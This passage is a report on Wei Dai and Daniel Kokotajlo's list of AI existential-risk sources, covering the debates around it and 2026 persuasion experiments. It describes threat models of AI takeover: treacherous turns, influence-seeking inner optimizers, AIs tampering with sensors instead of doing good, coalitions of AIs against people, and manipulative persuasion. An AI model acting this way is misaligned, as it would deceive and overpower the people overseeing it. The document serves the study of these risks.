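# "The Main Sources of AI Risk?": Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo's list, 2019 to 2026

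## Why Wei Dai made the list in March 2019

*The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, by Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), is a numbered list of ways artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe. Dai posted it on 21 March 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss the safety of advanced AI. It had 26 entries at first, most a single line long. Kokotajlo became a coauthor in January 2020, and by August 2021 the list had grown to 35 entries.

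Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the Crypto++ cryptography library and in 1998 proposed b-money, an early design for a digital currency. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him in June 2026, says he has long worked on AI safety, decision theory and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and what counts as solving one. Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher, worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, and now leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the scenario *AI 2027*.

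An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could have. The second half matters here because in many of the list's entries people survive but the future still goes badly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano broadly accepted a similar definition when Daniel Filan put it to him on Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), but he preferred to think of the expected fraction of humanity's potential lost, with no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses.

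Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a given danger would come about. A risk is disjunctive if any one of several events would bring it about, so preventing one of them does not remove the risk. Dai believed that AI risk is disjunctive, and he said so several times in early 2019.

### The argument over "foom"

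In August 2017 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, complained that AI risk was becoming an industry while hardly anyone examined its central premise, a sudden local takeover called "foom". In this scenario, a small team finds a way to improve its AI system's design. The improved system quickly finds further improvements, and within hours to months it is better than the rest of the world put together at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or improving itself.

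Hanson thought this unlikely. Without foom, he argued, society could treat AI systems much as it treats firms and governments. They too are more powerful than any individual, and law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in line, so outsiders could wait and deal with most problems as they appeared. As far as Hanson could tell, foom was still the main reason for society at large to be concerned now. (He allowed one other, a wish by the present generation to keep control over all later ones, and doubted that it was worth pursuing.)

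Dai drafted an answer that same month and left it in a folder. Eighteen months later, Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) reminded him of it. Hanson was responding to a report by Eric Drexler, who expected powerful AI to take the form of many narrow services, often from separate firms, none with enough scope to take over the world. Hanson welcomed the idea and repeated his view that innovation rarely comes in lumps large enough for one small system to leap ahead of everyone else.

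Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019) is short, and he posted it more or less as it had stood in 2017. It gives four reasons to work on alignment soon even if no single AI ever races ahead of the rest:

- Property rights will probably not hold up once AIs are far more capable than people. An intelligence explosion spread across the whole world would therefore be nearly as urgent a problem as a local one.
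- Aligned values, and strong controls to stop those values drifting, are an extra constraint on the design of an AI, and probably a costly one both to build and to run. If the first human-level AIs lack them, aligned AIs may never catch up.
- AIs' share of the economy will grow. The growth may be slow by their clock and fast by ours, leaving human values with a very small share of the universe even if property rights do hold.
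- Superintelligent AIs may follow soon after human-level ones, and could probably bend people's beliefs and values with propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments. Dai did not know how he would secure his own mind without an equally capable aligned AI to protect it, however safe his property was on paper.

The first of these reasons assumes that property rights fail, but the third and fourth apply even if property rights hold. Someone who trusts courts and contracts to restrain AIs has therefore answered one reason and left at least two unanswered, which is a small example of the disjunctive pattern. All four reasons do assume that AIs will far surpass people, or outcompete them, while alignment remains unsolved, so a reader who expects alignment to be easy and inexpensive can set all four aside.

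Hanson's reply in the comments was mostly about timing rather than the four reasons. He argued that if people will know much more later, and resources saved today can grow, then waiting is tempting in any scenario that comes with warning. He thought artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, was not remotely close, and that a few people keeping watch would be enough for now. Dai answered that talent does not accumulate the way money does, because a researcher who stays out of alignment today does not lead to more researchers later. He conceded that he knew of no really good argument that general intelligence would arrive within the next few decades. But his own case did not depend on one, because the safest approaches seemed to him to require solving hard philosophical problems that might take a century even if work started immediately. Hanson doubted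 that such work would be much use before anyone could see what the real systems looked like.

Dai quoted an interview in which Christiano gave a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 per cent chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), from that September, records him giving the same advice to hold back most effort until more is known.

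By then people in the field were also proposing alternatives to foom. On 17 March, four days before Dai's list, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) set out a two-part threat model as an alternative to the picture of one malicious machine that surprises its makers. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they cannot, such as less crime. Companies and governments come to rely on measures that increasingly diverge from what people wanted, and human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society is going. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. These score well in training because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence, so developers cannot easily remove them. The systems behave usefully until a crisis comes from which people could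 not recover.

This scenario was much broader than foom, but Dai still thought it too narrow. In the comments under Christiano's post, he wrote that AI catastrophe could happen in so many different ways that one scenario, even a broad one, might not cover most of the probability. He added five more, including AI-driven propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane, and groups of people who settle space with their AIs' help and build utopias that turn out to be terrible. He also still considered the older scenario of a sudden takeover quite plausible. Several of the five resemble entries on the list.

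Christiano sorted them differently, treating two as aggravating factors that left the broad outline of his story intact and the other three as separate problems, because his post covered only what happens if people fail to align AI with its operators' intentions. Dai admitted that he had missed this qualification, partly because of a formatting fault on the site where he read the post. He still worried that readers would remember a vivid story and might come to think of it as the main or only danger unless the writer stressed that it was one among many.

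### What Dai wanted the list to do

Dai made the list because there were so many causes of AI risk that it was getting hard to keep them all in mind. Part of his aim was to stress again that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several causes could be enough. A list suits that aim because it doesn't tie the risk to a single story. Dai also proposed using the finished list as a check, on the reasoning that if none of the things on it happens, most of the existential risk from AI is gone, at least "as far as we can determine".

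A catastrophe could come from a cause on the list or from one that nobody has written down. The total risk is therefore at most the chance that some listed cause occurs plus the chance of a catastrophe from an unlisted cause. Ruling out every entry would reduce only the first chance to zero, and the list doesn't help estimate the second. Dai asked readers whether he had missed anything important. He had, and nine more entries were added over the next two and a half years. One commenter, who had drawn up a map of AI failures three years earlier, estimated that people could then imagine around 100, though that map sorted failures by how they unfold rather than by cause, as Dai's list does.

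Another commenter suggested an entry for "something we haven't thought of". This would make the list formally complete, since every possible catastrophe would fall under some entry. But nobody could then finish the check, because they could never rule out a risk they hadn't thought of.

The check has other limits. It works in only one direction, because an entry that comes true is only a warning. Computing power could become very cheap (entry 26), for example, without any disaster following. Some entries are also hard to rule out even in principle. An engineer can look for a misplaced minus sign in a program, but it is much less clear how anyone could confirm that an AI's makers had avoided an error about the foundations of ethics (entry 8). Finally, each entry is a phrase, without the sequence of steps that a threat model lays out, so two careful readers could disagree about what would count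 as its happening, and therefore about whether it had been dealt with.

The list is easier to defend as a memory aid, because it can usefully remind researchers of dangers they had forgotten even if it leaves others out.

Dai acknowledged that the list was rough and that he had spent only a couple of hours on it. The entries overlap, and some are subcategories or causes of others. According to the list, poor global coordination (entry 2) leads to too little time and money for safety work (entry 1), and entry 6 may be a combination of entries 3 and 4. Dai mostly gave a danger its own entry when it seemed important to make it more salient, so the number of entries is not a count of separate risks. He thought that once the list included everything important, it might make sense to turn it into a graph showing which entries lead to others.

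### What people heard in the words "AI risk"

An argument about vocabulary ten months later showed how much narrower the common picture of AI risk still was. In January 2020 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, devoted an issue of the Alignment Newsletter to four conversations that the research group AI Impacts had held with people who were optimistic about AI safety: Christiano, Hanson, Adam Gleave and Shah himself. He wrote in the title that "AI risk" might be solved without further intervention from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. Shah estimated a chance of around 90 per cent that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without their help.

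Shah agreed with Dai that, other things being equal, risks that spare people alive today and only lower the value of the long-term future are more likely to occur, because fewer people will care about preventing them. Dai replied in the comments that, in that case, the title must refer to *some forms* of AI risk, and Shah should say so.

Shah answered that he was also optimistic about the other problems, including the philosophical ones. He also defended the wording. All four interviewees had independently taken the question to be about technical accidents, in which an AI system works against its makers by pursuing goals they did not intend. Shah called this pretty strong evidence of what people now think of when they hear "AI risk", whatever it had once meant, and said he assumed the same meaning when anyone other than Dai used the phrase.

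The sample was only four people, including Shah. Dai offered a simpler explanation, that the interviewers might have framed their question around accidents. People can also answer a question about accidents without believing that "AI risk" covers nothing else. Dai proposed two unambiguous terms, "technical accidental AI risk" and "AI-caused x-risk" ("x-risk" means existential risk), which left only the question of what "AI risk" on its own should mean. Shah replied that about five people reading the thread now had two clear terms, while everyone else had a confusing mishmash. He preferred to use words as his audience already used them, and was sceptical of choosing a definition and then trying to get everyone else to adopt it.

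A third participant, Matthew Barnett, stated flatly that "AI risk" is just shorthand for accidental technical risk. He feared that a wider meaning would turn the phrase into a buzzword, invite journalists to write about the Terminator, and lead machine-learning researchers to distrust the field. Dai replied that the earliest considered use he could find was in the title of a series by Luke Muehlhauser, who had defined the term as the risk of extinction caused by AI, with no mention of accidents. He also doubted that accidental technical risks could be clearly separated from other risks. An AI might come up with a moral argument that is wrong but persuasive, and people convinced by it might then order their AIs to do terrible things. That is partly a technical failure and partly a human one, and Dai saw no point in classifying it before calling it AI risk. Much of his list consists of similar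 cases, which a reader using Barnett's definition would have considered off topic.

Barnett said that Dai had mostly convinced him, chiefly on the history, but he kept some reservations. One was that, in his experience, people outside the community who heard about AI risk most often assumed it was neither technical nor about accidents. If so, the narrow meaning that Shah expected most listeners to assume was largely a habit of insiders, for whom Dai had written the list.

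## The 26 original entries

Dai and Kokotajlo number the entries but do not group them. This report sorts them into seven groups, and several entries would fit in more than one.

### Too little time, coordination or competitive safe design

Several entries describe conditions that make the other dangers more likely. Entry 1 is a shortage of time or resources for safety work, which an intelligence explosion or a race between developers could cause. Entry 2, poor global coordination, makes that shortage worse. Entry 26, very cheap computing power, would let more groups build powerful systems, perhaps by brute force and with little understanding of how they work. Entry 25 is the possibility that the most competitive type of AI is also too hard to align or use safely, so that careless developers outcompete careful ones.

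Entry 24, on goal-directed AIs, gives one reason to expect this. Dai thought such AIs, especially "utility maximizers", which choose whatever action scores highest on a fixed measure of how good the outcomes are, might gain an economic or military advantage because they resist manipulation better and cooperate with each other more easily.

The point about cooperation goes back to a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?*, in which Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, but they must then bargain, enforce contracts and accept that some good deals fail because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, since the people who run a large firm do not always act in its owners' interest. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI to pursue the goals of both. The third AI would have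 no private interests of its own, so merging could suit AIs much better than it suits companies.

Dai worked out what this would mean for people in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). The argument runs as follows:

1. AIs that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.
2. Hanson had hoped that AIs would respect human property because they would rely on the same laws in dealing with each other. If they don't need those laws, human property loses that protection.
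3. The ability to merge is probably a large part of what makes an AI competitive, so an AI that cannot merge falls behind.
4. A corrigible AI, one that lets people shut it down or change it, seemingly cannot merge with an AI that is not corrigible in the same way. The feature that makes it safe therefore also keeps it out of the coalition.

Critics doubted that AIs would have explicit utility functions to combine. Dai replied that they could still negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values. Each AI would have to check that the successor had the agreed values, and nobody has shown that this is possible for systems as opaque as neural networks. The danger may not depend on merging, though. A commenter under *Why not wait on AI risk*, a discussion of another Hanson essay, thought that AIs no better than humans at coordinating would probably still act together against people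 once they were likely to win. The commenter compared them to European powers, which fought each other but still cut their native allies out of the deals they made.

### Wrong goals and faulty designs

Entry 3 covers AIs whose makers specify the wrong goal and AIs that learn the wrong goal from data. One reader gave the example of an AI meant to maximise conscious flourishing that instead maximises dopamine in large brains.

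Entry 4 covers inner optimizers, which can pose a risk even when the stated goal is good. An inner optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal may differ from the one it was trained on. Because training rewards behaviour, it cannot easily separate a system that shares its developers' goals from one that behaves well for some other reason. In entry 6, the influence-seeking behaviour that Christiano described, that reason is a desire for influence.

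Entries 20 and 21 are about AIs that start out safe. In entry 20, an AI may behave well in conditions like those of its training but badly when conditions change. In entry 21, an AI may modify itself, or build a more advanced successor, and get the values wrong in the process. A reader proposed a related case in which an AI learns human values correctly, then revises its picture of the world and fails to carry the values over. If the old picture contained people and the new one contains only particles, it is unclear what "protect people" should mean.

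Entry 11 covers the remaining design and coding errors. Dai's two examples are an accidental minus sign in front of the utility function and a supposedly corrigible AI that turns out not to be corrigible.

The first of these happened within months. In 2019 OpenAI was fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings of its text. Training rewarded text that people would rate highly, and a separate penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from ordinary language. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* explains that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English while being trained to get the worst possible ratings. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, because OpenAI had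 told its raters to give such text very low marks.

The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only when training had finished. The raters had no way to stop the run. OpenAI suggested borrowing an idea from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the line.

Kokotajlo proposed the incident as an illustration for entry 11. It is a good one because most bugs make a program work badly or not at all, whereas this one left the model's skill intact and turned it against the purpose of the training. The bug did no damage because GPT-2 could only write text and someone looked at the results before anyone used them. To cause a catastrophe, a similar error would have to go unnoticed in a system able to act before anyone checked it.

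### Faster progress in the wrong things

Entry 5 is the risk that machine learning speeds up work on goals that are easy to measure more than work on goals that are not. This is the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. He returned to it in a comment under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, where he wrote that human reasoning is currently almost the only thing that steers the future. He added that AI will introduce other kinds of reasoning that can steer it too, and that human reasoning will have a smaller share of the influence even if people benefit enormously.

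Entry 7 is a similar worry about knowledge. AI might speed up risky technologies more than it speeds up the wisdom needed to use them safely. Dai drew one reason to expect this imbalance from the theory of computation. A proof can settle a mathematical dispute because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Philosophical disputes go through rounds of argument and counterargument, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle them. Training works best where someone can check the answers, so AI may advance quickly in mathematics and engineering and slowly in ethics. Forethought's 2026 interview with Dai still covered whether the wisdom of the leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, maths and science.

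An AI can be perfectly obedient and still add to both problems.

### Philosophical mistakes built into AI

Designing a very capable AI means taking a position on some philosophical questions, if only by default. Entry 8 is an error in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Suppose designers assume that morality is just people's current preferences, and build an AI to satisfy those. If there were moral facts to discover, this AI would never look for them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad say they think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They also discuss the argument that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that undermines those values.

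Entry 10 covers other philosophical errors, such as giving an AI the wrong prior (the probabilities it assigns before it sees any evidence) or the wrong decision theory (its rule for choosing between actions).

**Metaphilosophical error (entry 9).** A mistake in the method for answering philosophical questions could produce wrong answers to many of them and also prevent their correction. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) explains how this could happen. When people notice a question they don't know how to handle, such as whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern, they feel confused and start to argue. The process is painfully slow, and nobody can tell at a given moment whether it has reached the right answer.

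Developers might try to copy philosophical reasoning with machine learning. Dai divided it into three parts: people propose new arguments, they evaluate the arguments they have, and what they have heard gradually changes how they do both. A model might learn to evaluate arguments fairly well from examples. But new arguments are rare, so there is little data for learning the first part, and the third happens in people's heads, where no one can record it. Developers might therefore be tempted to train only the evaluator and then search for the arguments it scores highest. Such a system might agree with careful humans on every question anyone tests and still settle on different answers in the long run. If a civilisation then acted on those answers, it could waste most of the future's potential.

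One commenter thought that developers could manage without a full solution by building many models of philosophical reasoning, comparing them with each other and with human reasoning, and taking only actions that most of the models rated acceptable. Dai considered this much riskier than understanding philosophy properly, because all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had tested because nobody had discovered it yet. His objection is fair, but it sets a very high standard, since human philosophers might miss the same class of problems.

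**Acausal reasoning (entry 12).** This entry starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But if the two players reason so similarly that their choices match with probability *p*, a cooperator can expect 3*p* points and a defector *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is then better whenever *p* is above 5/7, about 71 per cent.

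People call this reasoning acausal because it works even if neither player affects the other. Caspar Oesterheld applies it to the whole universe or multiverse. If that is big enough, it probably contains other civilisations, and some of their inhabitants may reason as we do. If we give weight to their values, they are more likely to give weight to ours. He argues that, to get the full benefit, all participants should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions.

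An AI that counts only the effects it causes will miss out on these trades. If it overestimates how similar other agents are to it, it will give resources away and get nothing back. It might also give in to extortion by an agent it can never meet, because it reasons that such an agent might do something terrible unless it complies. The AI's readiness to comply is what gives the other agent a reason to make the threat. All this assumes that a correlation between choices is itself a reason to act, which only some decision theorists accept. If they are wrong, an AI would be mistaken to act on acausal reasons at all.

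### Human values that fail while humans stay in control

The next five entries would remain dangerous even if alignment were completely solved.

Entry 13, insufficient "metaphilosophical paternalism", is the risk that people reason badly about what is good and an AI that never corrects their reasoning carries out their mistakes. In entry 14, people use AI to do something terrible, such as causing suffering on a scale that nothing later could make up for, before they are wise enough to see that it is terrible. Entry 18, premature value lock-in, means fixing one conception of what is good so firmly that people can no longer correct it. A reader imagined a small version in which an AI sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. The governors first use it to check their own work, then come to rely on it, and finally lose track of which economic theories and political beliefs it contains.

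**Unintentional corruption of human values (entry 16).** Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and an attacker can search for inputs that fool them. Dai saw no reason to think human values are different, since people also formed them in a narrow range of circumstances.

Even an AI that sincerely tries to help may give people new powers faster than their moral development can keep up. In one of Dai's examples, a future computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient, and the player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off. The answer might depend on whether the player saves the game first, or whether an identical copy is running elsewhere, and few people have intuitions they could trust about this. By looking for what its users like most, the AI is also in effect searching for weak points in their motivation, and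 it may find something far more addictive than today's video games. When asked for moral advice, it may produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. If users then change their minds and give new orders, the AI can cause all these problems without disobeying anyone.

Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because people can also reason explicitly and notice when they can't rely on their intuitions. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction. He doubted that this check would protect people from a very capable persuader, since much less capable ones had drawn people into cults and Nazism.

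Entry 15 is deliberate corruption, in which people or unaligned AIs use AI to change others' values for their own benefit. Dai expected attackers to have the advantage. An AI can easily measure whether its target has adopted a belief, so it can learn to persuade. A defending AI has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. People could protect themselves by cutting off all contact with others, but that would stunt their moral growth.

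### Vast disvalue created by AIs

"Mind crime" (entry 17) is harm that an AI does by thinking. An AI might simulate people to predict how they will behave, and if the simulations were detailed enough to have experiences, some of them might suffer. One reader suggested that the AI should inspect any code for such harm before running it. Another replied that a thorough enough inspection might be as complex as running the code, and as likely to do harm.

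In entry 19, AIs extort each other. One threatens to create something terrible by the other's values, and if the threat fails, the first AI may carry it out to keep its threats credible. The outcome could be much worse than an empty universe. Entries 17 and 19 are more speculative than most of the list, and entry 17 also depends on whether simulated minds can feel anything, which is unsettled.

### People losing power or property

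In entries 22 and 23, people and the AIs aligned with them lose influence because they cannot compete with other AIs. In entry 22 they lose it suddenly, either through a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough, or because AIs stop respecting human property. In entry 23 they lose it gradually.

Entry 23 was one line in 2019. The fullest later account of it is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to attend to human wishes, even if no AI tries to seize power. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue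 from AI companies depends less on keeping its citizens content. Losses in one area add to losses in the others, since whoever holds economic power can also shape politics and culture.

People would still have votes and property for some time, and could use them to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because any company or country that held back would lose out to competitors, and because AI would weaken the influence that votes and property give people. Their case rests on reasoning rather than data, and readers who trust democratic institutions more will find it less alarming. It lays out the sequence of steps missing from Dai's one-line entry.

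### How much of the list is about takeover?

In March 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) announced their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A commenter, Greg Colbourn, objected that AI takeover mattered far more than the paper's other challenges, and quoted a reply Dai had written to the researcher Katja Grace. Moorhouse answered that a high existential risk from AI is not the same as a high risk of AI takeover. Colbourn called this splitting hairs and wrote that most of the list Dai had linked was about takeover, or at least about what AIs might do rather than what the humans controlling them might do.

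A comment from 15 October 2022 under Grace's article links to Dai and Kokotajlo's post.

Whether Colbourn was right depends on how one counts the entries. The count here excludes any entry that only makes other entries more likely, then sorts the rest by whose conduct does the harm. An entry in which an AI does the harm counts as takeover if it fits the description in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* of an advanced AI that is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it, or if it names a fault that would produce such an AI.

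| What the entry mainly describes | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, or a fault that would lead to it | 3, 4, 6, 11, 20, 21, 22 | 7 |
| Other harm through the conduct of AIs | 8, 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 19, 23 | 8 |
| Harm through what people and institutions do with AI | 5, 7, 13, 14, 15, 18 | 6 |
| Conditions that make other entries more likely | 1, 2, 24, 25, 26 | 5 |

Colbourn's first claim fails, since only 7 of the 26 entries are about takeover. Including the doubtful cases (23, 24 and 25) would make it 10, still less than half. His weaker claim holds narrowly, as 15 of the 26 concern the conduct of AIs. By 2025 the list had nine more entries. Under the same rule, 9 of the 35 are about takeover and 19 concern the conduct of AIs in general. Both majorities depend on entries 16 and 23, where the AIs may be doing just what their owners ask. Without those two, the counts fall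 to 13 of 26 and 17 of 35. Moorhouse's distinction was therefore real, and someone worried only about takeover would leave most of Dai's list unaddressed.

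## How the list grew and why upkeep stopped

The list gained nine entries in five batches. Dai added the first four in June 2019, and the other five came after Kokotajlo took over the editing. Dai and Kokotajlo credit readers by name for three of the nine.

| Entry | Added | Suggested by | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 13 June 2019 | William Saunders | People can align one AI with one person, but not many AIs with many people |
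| 28 | 13 June 2019 | Wei Dai | The economics of advanced AI concentrate power among its human overseers |
| 29 | 13 June 2019 | Michael Cohen | Nobody can give an AI any goal about the real world |
| 30 | 13 June 2019 | William Saunders | A group with a narrow range of values controls the AIs |
| 31 | 3 February 2020 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AIs commit themselves too early, or hesitate too long |
| 32 | 11 March 2020 | no name given | "Demons in imperfect search" |
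| 33 | 4 October 2020 | no name given | Persuasion tools or other narrow AI ruin society's ability to work out what is true |
| 34 | 31 August 2021 | no name given | Narrow AI enables many people to destroy the world |
| 35 | 31 August 2021 | no name given | Many powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have reasons to do it |

Five of the nine added sources (28, 30, 33, 34 and 35) are mainly about what people and institutions do with AI, compared with six of the original 26, so the list's focus moved further from AI takeover as it grew.

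### What the additions mean

Saunders illustrated entry 27 with a result from a paper by the researcher Andrew Critch. Suppose two people who disagree about the facts share an AI, and they want a plan that can't be improved for one of them without becoming worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs. The AI must then give more weight to whichever of them predicts better. If they start with an equal say, and one gave a 90 per cent chance to what then happened while the other gave it 30 per cent, their shares become three quarters and one quarter. Both might accept this in advance, because each expects to be right. Saunders worried that AIs bargaining on people's behalf would divide the future this way even though the people didn't want it, perhaps based on predictions about irrelevant matters. Dai replied with a paper that criticises the principle behind Critch's result because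 agreement between people with different beliefs can be spurious.

Entries 28 and 30 are closely related. Entry 28 is about who ends up with power, which ordinary economics could determine without anyone planning it. Entry 30 is about what the powerful then do, such as a religious or ideological group imposing its values on everyone else. Saunders conceded that AI design would not be the only cause, but thought designers' choices, such as how many people's values to load into a system and when, could matter.

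**Entry 29** began as an objection to entry 3, on misspecified or wrongly learned goals. Cohen, the reader who gave the dopamine example, thought this wording misplaced the likely failure, because it suggests that developers can aim an AI at a target and merely pick a bad one. He imagined an indestructible magic box that prints on a screen the true amount of good in the world. Nobody would have to specify anything, but developers still wouldn't know how to build an agent that raises the number by doing good, rather than one that takes over the world and tampers with the cameras pointed at the screen. Cohen called this the most fundamental source of AI risk and asked whether entry 3 was meant to include it. Dai wasn't sure and suggested a separate entry, possibly named "wireheading". Cohen proposed a more general wording, which Dai used.

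Kokotajlo argued for **entry 31**, on "commitment races", before he became an editor. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve. This puts pressure on each driver to throw away the wheel first, before thinking it through, and if both do, they crash. AIs able to bind themselves to threats or demands could face the same pressure. Kokotajlo thought that entries 12 and 19 covered most of this problem but not all of it.

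The "demons" of entry 32 resemble inner optimizers, though the entry calls them distinct. Training improves a system in small steps, each based on how nearby versions perform. Something could in principle arise inside the system that makes every nearby version look worse, and it would then survive without helping the system do its job.

The labels in entries 34 and 35 come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that some inventions would devastate civilisation by default. In a "type 1" vulnerable world, destruction becomes so easy that a small group can cause it. The list's example is research tools that make weapons of mass destruction much cheaper. In a "type 2a" world, the danger comes from powerful actors such as states, which might have good reason to strike first.

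### Entry 33 and the persuasion experiments of 2026

By 2026 researchers had tested part of entry 33 directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AIs moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

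The AIs' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which speakers were making things up. That finding is most relevant to entry 33, which is more about how well a society can tell what is true than about any one opinion.

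Five to ten months later, though, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to take part in a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more ordinary situation with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 points. Since a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

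Evidence from real campaigns points the same way. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that when one US campaign sent chatbot messages to voters before the 2026 midterms, only 1.7 per cent replied. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted in key races. The election result is weak evidence, because many things influence voters and adverts don't work the way conversations do.

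This evidence makes entry 33 less alarming for anyone worried that chatbots are quietly changing people's politics, but it is much less relevant to the rest of the entry. An experiment compares people who live in the same society, so it can't detect a decline that affects all of them at once. The entry also covers "some other form of narrow AI", and Tadepalli deliberately left out AIs that control what a platform recommends.

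### Why the editing stopped

In his first comment, Kokotajlo called the list important enough to update continually and said he would update it himself someday if Dai didn't. Ideally, he wanted it to have its own web page with no overlapping entries, each with a catchy name, a concise explanation, a memorable and plausible example, and plenty of links to the literature. Dai answered "Please do", explaining that he was too easily distracted for long-term maintenance, and asked the site's administrators to give Kokotajlo editing rights. Kokotajlo woke up to find himself listed as an author. He hadn't had that in mind, but said it motivated him to follow through.

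He later added an update saying "It has failed to motivate me." He had made only one or two edits, far short of the "thorough encyclopedic accounting" he had envisioned. Another reader then offered to build and help maintain a website. Kokotajlo replied that, now that years had passed, the next step was probably a different format, maybe a gigantic Venn diagram. Someone would first have to work out how to reorganise the material, he said. He was still willing to make edits that others sent him.

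The reader built a prototype at airisk.wiki anyway and asked what features it needed. The reader planned a page for each risk, which anyone could log in and edit, but did not know how to represent the connections between risks. The exchange ends there, and the wiki seems never to have been finished. In late November 2026, the last dated addition to Dai and Kokotajlo's list was still the one from 31 August 2021.

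Both editors gave personal reasons, which may be explanation enough for unpaid work. But the format also made the job harder. Anyone can add a line in a minute, whereas Kokotajlo's plan called for 35 short essays and a decision about every overlap. The additions made the overlaps worse. Entry 31 came with a note that it overlaps "significantly" with entries 27, 19 and 12, and a numbered list can show this only in a note. A Venn diagram would show overlaps but not causes, which Dai's proposed graph was meant to show. A strict Venn diagram of 35 sets would also need more than 34 billion regions, one for every combination, so someone would have had to merge most of the entries first.

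### Finding gaps, and a shorter version

One easy part of Kokotajlo's plan did get done. A commenter asked for a link to the best reference post beside each entry, partly because entries without one would show what still needed writing. Dai added links where he could find suitable posts. This made the list useful for distillation, which means rewriting scattered or difficult research as a short, clear explanation, because writers could look for a subject among the entries that had no link.

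A missing link only hints that a danger lacks a good explanation, since one may exist that Dai didn't know about. A link shows only that someone has written about the danger, not that anyone has explained it well. And once nobody maintains the links, a danger without one stays that way even after someone explains it.

The volunteers and specialists behind AISafety.info, an introductory site, shortened the material instead. Their *What are the main sources of AI existential risk?* covers about a dozen of the entries in a few short paragraphs and lists. It separates ways an AI could become dangerous, such as misspecified goals, from features of the world that make disaster harder to avoid, such as too little time or coordination. It then mentions value lock-in, powerful weapons, philosophical errors and concentration of power. An earlier version named only cheaper hardware as a source of acceleration,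 as entry 26 does. The later version adds better algorithms and more investment.

A newcomer can read the short answer in a minute and get a fair picture, but it omits mind crime, extortion between AIs, commitment races and the corruption of human values. These are among the dangers a reader is least likely to think of unaided, so the short answer is a poor substitute for the list as a memory aid.

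### Other ways to arrange the dangers

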